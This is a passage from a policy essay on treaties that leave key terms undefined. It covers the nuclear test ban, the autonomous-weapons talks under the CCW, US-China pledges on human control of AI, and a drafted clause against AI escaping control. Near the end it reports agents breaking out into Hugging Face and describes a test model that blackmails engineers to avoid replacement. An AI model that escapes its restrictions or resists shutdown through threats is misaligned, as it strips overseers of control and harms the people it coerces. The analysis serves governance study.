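In an analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, the American government says that defining a nuclear explosion in the text was unnecessary and "probably would be problematic". The analysis lists activities that the United States regards as legal, such as subcritical experiments and laser fusion, even though some release nuclear energy. Britain's 1995 pledge was more loosely worded and ruled out test explosions involving "any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small". Taken literally, those words could rule out subcritical experiments, which Britain has since carried out with the United States.

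The shared reading also has a weak legal basis. It rests mainly on statements that five governments made during the talks, which are part of the negotiating record, not a subsequent agreement. The statements are good evidence here because each government spoke publicly and the other negotiators relied on what it said. But no conference of the members has adopted the reading, and none can until the treaty enters into force.

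### The accusations against Russia and China

The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them have not ratified, including the United States, China and Russia. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, critics cited the missing definition, although doubts about verification and the reliability of old warheads probably mattered more. Russia cancelled its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the United States. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, counts 179 ratifications.

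American officials have said since 2019 that Russia has probably carried out tests that break the zero-yield standard. Their accusation against China became specific this year. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 6 February Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, another official, Christopher Yeaw, cited a magnitude 2.75 signal from near China's test site and called the event "supercritical". He said China had muffled the blast by "decoupling", or setting it off in a large underground cavity.

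China called the claims "outright lies" and a pretext for American tests, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*. In February 2026, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, noted that no other government had confirmed the allegation. The Arms Control Association calls the seismic data inconclusive because instruments cannot always distinguish a tiny nuclear blast from a chemical one or a small earthquake.

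This is mainly a dispute about facts. China denies setting off any nuclear explosion, rather than arguing that a small one is legal. A definition in the treaty would not have settled the matter. On-site inspections might have, but the treaty allows them only after it enters into force. The Arms Control Association (2025) blames the delay on the "onerous" rule that 44 particular states must ratify the treaty first. That rule is precise, and it has done more harm to the ban than the vague phrase in Article I.

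A numerical limit could have made things worse. In 1995 the Pentagon wanted to permit tests of up to 500 tonnes. That rule could have allowed tests in the hundreds of tons, like the ones the United States now accuses China of preparing.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

In October 2025 President Trump directed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2025) describe how some people thought he meant explosions and others thought he meant missiles, and how the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear up the confusion. Yeaw gave a fuller answer in February 2026. According to RFE/RL, he ruled out a return to the huge atmospheric blasts of the Cold War but indicated that Washington would not keep to strict zero yield if its rivals did not.

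If the United States acted on this, it would weaken the shared reading as well as the moratorium. Other governments could say that a country that helped establish the reading had abandoned it, and the treaty text alone would give them less to cite than a written definition would. As of October 2026, the United States had not carried out the threat. It set off an underground blast on 30 September, but The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026) reports that the blast used chemical explosives and aimed to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests.

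A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Visits would address the main problem, which is that a subcritical experiment and a slightly supercritical one can look the same from outside. Campaigners had recommended transparency measures at test sites as early as 2005, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature at the time. The three-way summit in November produced a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks, but no timetable or arms-control commitment.

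### What each design gained and lost

| | Crime of aggression | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Left open in the original treaty | The whole definition and the conditions for a trial | The smallest release of energy that counts as an explosion |
| Effect in the meantime | No trials for aggression at this court | A ban respected in practice by nearly all states, though not yet in force |
| How the meaning was settled | Amendments adopted after 12 years | Public pledges by five governments before signature |
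| Main weakness today | The court can rarely use its definition | Nobody has the right to inspect a suspected breach |

The aggression clause gained a definition that most lawyers can work with, and its drafters avoided asking judges to define the crime during a trial. The definition took twelve years and the power to use it another eight, and those who feared prosecution lost nothing while they waited. When the definition came, they bargained for exemptions instead of vaguer wording. States may have agreed on the meaning of aggression partly because so few of them would ever have to answer for it, but the new tribunal for Ukraine would have been much harder to set up without an agreed text to borrow.

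The test ban achieved more, and sooner. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Since then, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested, a handful of times. The treaty is only part of the reason, because the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing before the talks began, and simulation had made testing less necessary for them. But if the drafters had delayed the ban until they agreed on a definition of a nuclear explosion, the nuclear powers could have kept testing in the meantime and would have had a good reason never to agree on one.

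The undefined area has been tolerable partly because it covers so few cases. On any reading, a test as large as India's or North Korea's is an explosion and a computer simulation is not. In 1998, by contrast, delegations disagreed about whether whole classes of military action counted as "aggression".

The principle that crimes need a definition applies differently to the two bans. Article I binds governments, which face diplomatic pressure or sanctions for a breach, not prison, so a disputed boundary is not unfair in the way a vague crime is. But the treaty also requires each member to forbid its own people to carry out nuclear explosions, and a physicist on trial could fairly ask what counted as one. An AI prohibition could also start as a duty on governments, with a clear core and a disputed boundary. If it also threatened engineers with prison, legislators would need to define the crime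 before anyone stood trial.

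## The autonomous weapons talks and their missing definition

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing an AI prohibition of roughly this kind, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. No other proposed AI ban has come as close to formal negotiation, but for most of that time the delegations could not agree on what the ban would cover.

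### A treaty built for adding bans

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework convention adopted in 1980 that now has 128 members. Its main text contains almost no rules about weapons. The rules are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state that joins has to accept only two of them.

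Campaigners often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because states banned those weapons before any army had used them in battle. Its text is very exact, covering lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and setting the threshold at eyesight worse than 20/200 on the standard chart. But a blinding laser is one kind of device with one purpose, and few armies badly wanted one. Autonomy is harder to isolate, because an army can add it to almost any drone, missile or ship it already owns.

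CCW members decide by consensus, as the climate conference does, so one state can block a new protocol or even the mandate to discuss one.

### Five ideas of an autonomous weapon

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016. The members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all members and has met since 2017. The delegations came to the talks with quite different weapons in mind.

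| Who proposed it | Key wording | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, 2012 | Can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator | Some systems already in service, such as certain air defences |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" | The same, and arguably some mines |
| Britain, 2017 | "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" | Nothing that existed |
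| China, 2018 | Five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started | Hardly anything a general would buy |
| Russia, 2019 | "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that need no operator | Robotic vehicles and aircraft, but not self-guided missiles |

*Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, points out that the American and Red Cross definitions both centre on selecting and attacking targets without a person. The other three look more like attempts by governments to keep their own plans outside the definition. China said in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but under its own definition it would have had to give up very little. While definitions like these were under consideration, a government's support for a "ban" was almost no guide to what it would give up.

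### "Meaningful human control" and its replacements

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 suggested specifying what people must keep doing, whatever the weapon, and called it "meaningful human control". Lawyers could agree on the phrase without defining autonomy, but they then had to ask what made control meaningful. A commander who picks an area and a two-hour window has some control, and so does an operator who has ten seconds to approve each target on a screen.

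The United States disliked the phrase "meaningful human control". Its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary with the weapon and the battlefield. The eleven guiding principles that CCW members endorsed in 2019 use neither phrase and refer instead to "human-machine interaction".

Al-Monitor (2026) reports that by March 2026 the draft under discussion proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". The drafters had combined the rival nouns and added a qualifier that lets the content vary from case to case. The order of the nouns may since have changed. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, the group's chair and the American delegate both appear to refer to "control and human judgment", which detaches "human"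 from "control". Italy's delegate added that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly".

Russia also supports human control, but told the same meeting that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. On that reading, each state decides what the duty requires, just as each decides what counts as a "national emergency" under the patent rules, except that here the people at risk live in another country.

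### From definition to "characterization"

In 2023 the members told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could turn out to be a treaty, a political declaration or a manual, so governments that opposed a treaty could still take part in the drafting. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round.

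GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) never defined a lethal autonomous weapon. The December version describes only what such a weapon "can be characterized as", after a bracketed phrase limiting the description to "the purpose of these elements". Using "characterized" instead of "defined" let delegations accept the description for drafting purposes without conceding that it should set the limits of a ban.

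On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus, including a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons. The report describes such a weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The weapon must be "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target without an operator intervening, and the attack must be one that "results in loss of life".

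Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari explains that this wording would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch told delegates that the new words meant the same and avoided terms they might understand differently. Sari doubts that they mean the same. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, so it may be impossible to say beforehand which pieces make up "the weapon". Governments might even have to extend the legal reviews required for new weapons to equipment that merely could feed into an attack.

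The phrase about loss of life, which was missing from the December and June drafts, raises a similar problem. It might exclude a gun built only to shoot down drones. But the test is what the system is "capable of", and such a gun could probably also hit a crewed aircraft.

The report also excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and the timing, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese article based on UN documents. This sensibly leaves out ordinary homing missiles, but it may also leave out software that lists targets for officers to approve, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, noted that an earlier version of the characterization would not have covered such software.

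### Prohibiting some, regulating others

Many governments came to favour a two-tier approach, in which a treaty would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulate the rest. This makes the exact definition of an autonomous weapon somewhat less important. A broad definition would not ban every weapon it covers, because the ban applies only to a smaller group described by their effects.

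The draft of July 2026 did this. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph that prohibited using a weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The ICRC supported it and called the draft characterization "workable and principled", but thought the text mostly repeated existing law. It asked for two additional rules:

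- a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people
- a limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which earlier drafts had contained

The second rule exists because other targets can change status. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be full of commuters when the weapon finds it in the afternoon.

The text included neither rule, and negotiators removed more from it on the last day. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards deleted in a closed meeting. These included requirements that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and that people review AI-selected targets before a strike. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and smaller delegations struggled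 to keep up. Austria later complained of "fundamental changes" that a few delegations introduced at the last minute.

The two-tier structure survived with very little in the upper tier. France still saw "clear prohibitions" in the result, but by November the ICRC had concluded that the group had only confirmed general principles and had failed to agree on the content of any prohibition. The ICRC's reading is more accurate, because a rule that repeats the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks prohibits no additional weapons.

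### The November 2026 conference

The members met in Geneva on 16 November for a review conference, held about every five years, to decide what to do with the report. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the opening in a dispute over observers' rights. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and the proposals for the group's next mandate differed widely.

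| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Compromise tabled at the conference | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument, nature undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

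*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the compromise unravelled. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his assignment of blame is partisan, but he gives a specific sequence of wordings. On Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody present seemed able to explain. This became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning the text still directed the group to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions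 were gone.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but set no binding limits. The group must also recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while admitting that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

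The group's 2021 mandate was already to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In five years, what it is asked to elaborate has gone from measures to elements to an instrument, which is slow progress. The conference also endorsed the September elements, so every member that took part has approved the characterization.

*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, gives the number of supporters halfway through the week. Russia and the United States led the opposition, while other states took positions in between. Britain wanted a mandate with "broad support", India wanted more time for deliberation, and China asked for something "mutually acceptable". France said it could accept negotiations but would work towards a mandate that everyone could join.

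### How much the missing definition mattered

There is a serious case that definition was the problem and that the talks needed their twelve years. The American delegate said in September that an agreed characterization "has long eluded us", partly because the technology kept changing and partly because a text could easily cover too much or too little. If Britain, China and the Red Cross had all agreed to prohibit autonomous weapons in 2018, their differing definitions would have meant three different prohibitions. The September wording has not ended the argument, as Sari shows.

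The lack of an agreed characterization was probably not the main obstacle. Every member had accepted one, yet no holdout changed position in the eleven weeks after September. Russia told the preparatory meeting that its position "remains unchanged" and that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. In November it refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which do not depend on what an autonomous weapon is. France had unresolved questions too, such as how to review a system after modification, but was willing to negotiate.

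The test is imperfect because states can easily agree on a description when nothing binding depends on it, much as they readily accepted a wide definition of "AI system" in the Council of Europe's convention. If a ban had been attached, the American lawyers would surely have fought over "capable of". But states usually have that fight during a negotiation, so the prospect of it is a poor reason to refuse to start one.

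The opponents have substantive arguments. The United States argued in a 4 November paper that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that governments can update a non-binding text quickly and apply it at once without ratification. It may also want to stay free to change its own policy. Tan reports that in June President Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which has several safeguards similar to those deleted in Geneva.

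### What the veto added

In the CCW, unlike in most treaty talks, two powerful states can stop a hundred others from writing a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states said that the rolling text was good enough to start negotiating from, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. If the conference had been able to vote, it would almost certainly have opened negotiations on a protocol.

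The rule also benefited both camps. Because no state could be outvoted, Russia, the United States, China and India stayed in the talks and accepted a common description of the weapon. A treaty written without them would lack that agreement. Japan and South Korea value the forum for this reason. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also warned against taking the subject to another forum.

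On balance, the main obstacle to a binding rule was that the states with the most to lose did not want one, and the consensus requirement let them block it. The missing definition was the third obstacle. It probably slowed the first several years of talks and gave unwilling governments a respectable reason to keep talking, but they still refused a binding rule after they had a definition.

Article 8 of the CCW weakens the veto slightly by letting a majority of members require a conference on a new protocol. In September, Panama suggested exploring that route. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members ready to negotiate in August, one more than the 65 needed for a majority of the 128 members. But the conference must adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original treaty, by consensus.

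### Through the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can make decisions by vote. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/62, which arranged consultations in New York the following May that were open to every UN member, including those outside the CCW. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee called on CCW members to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The text returns the issue to the CCW in Geneva, so it adds pressure without opening a second negotiation.

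The Assembly could go further, and it has previously adopted treaties that were blocked in other forums. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Geneva conference that had drafted it, so Australia brought the text to New York, where the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it five days later. In both cases the negotiators already had a finished text, which the autonomous weapons talks lack. A closer precedent is the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which states negotiated from the start under an Assembly mandate that allowed voting, though none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

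An Assembly treaty on autonomous weapons would probably look similar at first. Its drafters could restore the human review of targets and the ban on attacking people, since they would no longer need wording that Russia would accept. But the armies furthest ahead with these weapons would be free to ignore it. Supporters answer that a clear rule can still shame outsiders and guide their allies and suppliers, as the 1997 landmine treaty did for a time. However, five European states near Russia announced in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

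Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject in other forums would be "counterproductive". The expert group next meets on 1 March 2027, and it cannot recommend a legal form for its text if either Russia or the United States blocks the recommendation.

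## Drafting an AI red line with an undefined term

Outside the Geneva weapons talks, the American and Chinese leaders have discussed human control of AI in phrases vague enough for both to accept. Those phrases are a useful starting point for a drafter, because an AI red line would have little effect without both countries.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

When Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, both presidents affirmed the need to maintain "human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

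The sentence obliges neither government to do anything. It affirms a need without specifying who must meet it, and it leaves "human control" undefined. The term plainly excludes a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it is much less clear whether it excludes software that reads the radar, reports an incoming attack and gives a president six minutes to approve the strike it recommends. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that this was never a formal agreement. Each side thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The sentence still has a modest use, since a government that handed launch decisions to a machine would have to explain why it had changed its position.

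This year's talks between the United States and China have led to two small commitments on AI. The presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May, but Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, notes that they signed nothing. On 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The same day, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials were discussing guardrails in private. Two days later the governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

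The dialogue and the channel are the only results that require anyone to act, and the channel's central term, "incident", is undefined. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

The United States and China have not settled on a name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. American officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, but if the phrase appeared in a treaty, a government that wanted a narrow treaty could later insist that it covers only machines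 smarter than people.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reports of their agreement mention "joint guardrails" or "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary, says they discussed superintelligence without defining it. "Joint" suggests one set of rules for both countries and "minimum" suggests only that the rules would be few, but neither word commits anyone to a particular rule. At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

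In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is one president's request, reported by his own side, so it binds neither country.

The American account is bolder but comes only from remarks to a television channel. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent giving several versions of the agreement in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. If a general ordered an offensive and left an AI to pick every target, that would breach the version about any decision but comply with the version about major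 operations.

"Involved" is also weaker than "control", because an officer who receives a copy of the order is involved. Xinhua's account mentions no military agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the agreement in writing.

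### Published designs: words and numbers

Scholars and campaigners have already drafted or outlined several AI treaties. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) favour a framework convention with a wide scope, combined with specific obligations on issues where states already agree. A drafter who leaves a term undefined can choose the interim duty in the same way, by looking for cases that every government already condemns.

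*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a convention with supporting protocols to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make decisions about it that the world accepts as legitimate. The proposed AI safety protocol aims to help governments "prevent and mitigate severe AI risks to global public safety". "Severe" would have the same function in this protocol as "dangerous" has in the climate convention.

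*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that the CIGI group would also set two thresholds. Above a "tolerable" level of risk, only an international joint laboratory could develop AI, and above an "unacceptable" level nobody could "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". Both thresholds are stated only in words, so some institution would have to decide which systems exceed them.

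The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, chose numbers instead. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), measures the arithmetic that goes into building a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Nobody may train a system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed.
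- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to modify a model that existed before the treaty.
- Training above 10²² FLOP is legal but monitored.

An inspector can apply these limits. A leading chip of that period, Nvidia's H100, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running for a week, or about 600,000 seconds, perform close to 10²² operations (16 × 10¹⁵ × 600,000). The ban begins at a hundred times that amount, or about 1,600 chips running for a week, which is hard to hide. The draft also has a technical body that follows trends in AI and can adjust the thresholds, much as the ozone treaty's members can tighten their limits on listed chemicals.

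The institute argues for counting operations because they are "relatively easy to define and measure". But a computation's size is only a proxy for its danger. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit protects people less each year. The draft therefore restricts research on better algorithms too, in a separate article. It is much harder to say where such research begins than to count chips, so the draft still has a vague boundary despite its precise training limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had also passed that limit. Many of their developers had released them for anyone to download, so the draft tries to stop people from modifying these models heavily rather than trying to recall them.

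These proposals set precise compute thresholds, but the numbers differ. According to the 2025 review, Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium, while MIRI would ban it altogether above that level. Bilge would hand development to a joint laboratory from 10²³ FLOP and sets a further threshold at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Negotiators who chose a numerical threshold would still have to agree on the number, but they would know exactly what they disagreed about.

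### An illustrative clause

Some red lines cannot be expressed as a number, such as a ban on AI systems that escape human control. People mean at least three things by "control". In the red-lines campaign's item on systems that their operators cannot shut down, control means the power to stop a system. In its item on systems that replicate "without explicit human authorisation", control means keeping a system within limits that people have set. Bessent's version comes closest to a rule that a person must take part in each important decision. A treaty that left "human control" undefined would let governments sign with any of the three meanings in mind.

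The clause below shows how a drafter might still use the phrase. It is an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it.

> 1. Each Party shall use all means at its disposal to prevent any AI system under its jurisdiction, including any it operates itself, from escaping human control, whether or not any person intends the escape.
> 2. Until paragraph 3 or 4 supplies a definition, "escaping human control" covers at least any case in which an AI system, without authorisation from the people responsible for it, gets past the restrictions they placed on it and enters computers that belong to others. The Party concerned shall stop the system at once and notify the other Parties within 72 hours. It shall also report to the Panel, within 30 days, any test in which a system tried to prevent people from stopping it. Each signatory shall apply this paragraph from the day it signs,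 as far as its constitution allows.
> 3. The Conference of the Parties shall adopt a definition within twelve months of this agreement's entry into force, on a proposal from the Panel. If it cannot reach consensus, it shall decide by two-thirds of the Parties voting, including a majority of the Parties where a developer has trained a system with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and a majority of the others. The definition may widen paragraph 2 but may not narrow it.
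> 4. If the Conference misses that date, "escaping human control" shall also cover any case in which an AI system acts to prevent the people responsible for it from stopping it, in use or in a test. A Party does not breach this paragraph if the developer reports the behaviour seen in a test and withholds the system until it has corrected the fault. This paragraph applies until the Conference adopts a definition.
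> 5. A Party that voted against a definition may opt out of it within 90 days by giving its reasons in writing. Paragraphs 2 and 4 then bind it instead.

Paragraph 1 imposes a duty of conduct, so a single escape would not automatically put a government in breach. It includes the words about intention because a ban based on purpose, like the one on biological weapons, would miss the accidents that people fear most. It also covers a government's own systems, and military and intelligence agencies would fight hardest to remove that phrase.

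The clause does not cover a criminal who tells an AI to break into a bank, because the AI is doing what the person running it authorised. Ordinary computer crime laws already apply to that case.

The interim duty in paragraph 2 covers only cases that all three meanings of control include, and the Conference cannot remove those cases later. The duty also gives governments something to do in the first year, since a government without the legal power to order a company to stop a system would have to pass a law granting that power.

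The Panel could be new, or the parties could use the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Xinhua reported that Guterres told the Security Council this panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. Because it only assesses evidence, it would need a new mandate before it proposed legal definitions. Members' expertise should also be better matched than that of the delegations at the 2024 US–China talks on AI in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that the United States sent technical experts, China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Each member state could nominate one engineer and one official.

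The voting rule follows the Montreal Protocol's rule for adjusting limits, with separate majorities for states that host advanced developers and for all other states. A threshold number of operations determines which states are in the host group. The treaty therefore doesn't need a fixed list of countries like the one Turkey spent years trying to leave, although members would have to raise the threshold from time to time. The threshold is an imperfect proxy, but this does little harm because it affects only how votes are grouped.

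The opt-out ensures that governments nervous about signing can never be bound by wording they neither saw before signing nor accepted later. Under the Stockholm Convention on toxic pollutants, a member that opts out of an addition escapes the new duty altogether. But here, if a state refuses the definition, paragraphs 2 and 4 apply instead, and they may well be stricter.

### One clear case and one disputed case

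The clear case is the July break-out, when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. Attorneys general in 15 American states told the company to preserve evidence (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). If the United States had already signed the clause, paragraph 2 would apply even without a definition in the treaty, because the agents got past their restrictions without authorisation and entered somebody else's computers. The American government would have to make sure the agents stopped and tell the other parties within 72 hours.

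An American lawyer would do better to argue that the government had used all the means at its disposal, as paragraph 1 requires, than that OpenAI never lost control because its staff could have switched the agents off. If the staff could not have done so before the agents got into Hugging Face, OpenAI had lost control even in that sense. If they could have and did not, the government would face difficult questions about whether it had met the requirement in paragraph 1.

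The clause creates no inspectors, so it depends on the developer admitting what it has done. If the developer doesn't tell its government, the government has nothing to report.

For the disputed case, suppose a developer tests a new model inside a sealed simulation. The model learns that engineers plan to replace it, finds an embarrassing secret about one of them in invented emails, and threatens to reveal it unless they leave the model running. Stanciuc notes that published evaluations from more than one laboratory have found this kind of blackmail, and Türk, the UN human rights chief, regards an AI that does it as "too powerful".

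Whether the model has escaped human control depends on what "control" means. If it means the power to stop a system, the model has not escaped, since the engineers can end the simulation whenever they like. If it means keeping a system within limits that people have set, the model probably has escaped. If it means that a person takes part in each important decision, one could point out that nobody approved the threat. A ban that leaves the term undefined doesn't settle the question, so each government could choose the answer that suited it.

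The clause sets a timetable for resolving the disagreement. Suppose the treaty enters into force in January 2028 and the test takes place in March. The model has not reached anyone else's computers, so the developer may carry on, but its government must report the test to the Panel by April. The Panel can use this and similar reports to propose a definition. If the Conference adopts one that excludes simulated threats, the test creates no further obligations. If the Conference has not adopted a definition by January 2029, the default takes effect. A developer whose model tries blackmail in a later test must then report it and withhold the model until the fault is fixed. The default does not penalise a company for having released the model in 2028, but if the behaviour recurs in 2029, the company's government must act.

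The exception for developers who report is essential because if a bad test result alone put a country in breach, its companies would have a strong reason to stop running such tests.

### How long earlier definitions took

A twelve-month deadline is much shorter than the time most treaties have taken to settle the meaning of an undefined term. The table shows the time from each treaty's adoption or opening for signature to the first shared or judicial decision that settled the meaning.

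| Term or rule left open | Treaty | Settled | Years | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules for emissions trading | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 2001 | 4 | The conference, because trading could not start without them |
| "Protection" from tobacco smoke | Tobacco convention, 2003 | 2007 | 4 | The conference, in guidelines the treaty asked for |
| Aggression | ICC statute, 1998 | 2010 | 12 | Members, by amendment, but with no trials possible until 2018 |
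| Whose ratifications count | Basel ban on waste exports, 1995 | 2011 | 16 | The conference, by consensus |
| "Dangerous" climate interference | Climate convention, 1992 | 2010 | 18 | The conference, with a 2°C limit but no formal definition |
| Whether "biological agents" include those that harm plants and animals | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 1991 | 19 | A review conference |
| "Law enforcement" | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 2021 | 28 | Members, by vote, for one group of chemicals |
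| "Scientific research" | Whaling convention, 1946 | 2014 | 68 | A court, without defining it |

The median delay is 17 years, which probably understates the usual delay because the table leaves out terms that nobody has ever settled, such as "national minority". The eight treaties were also chosen for their interest, so they are a poor statistical sample. In the two quickest cases, the conference had an explicit task, and members who wanted the system to work could not use it properly until the task was finished. The subjects were also easier than aggression or dangerous warming, so the procedure cannot fully explain their speed.

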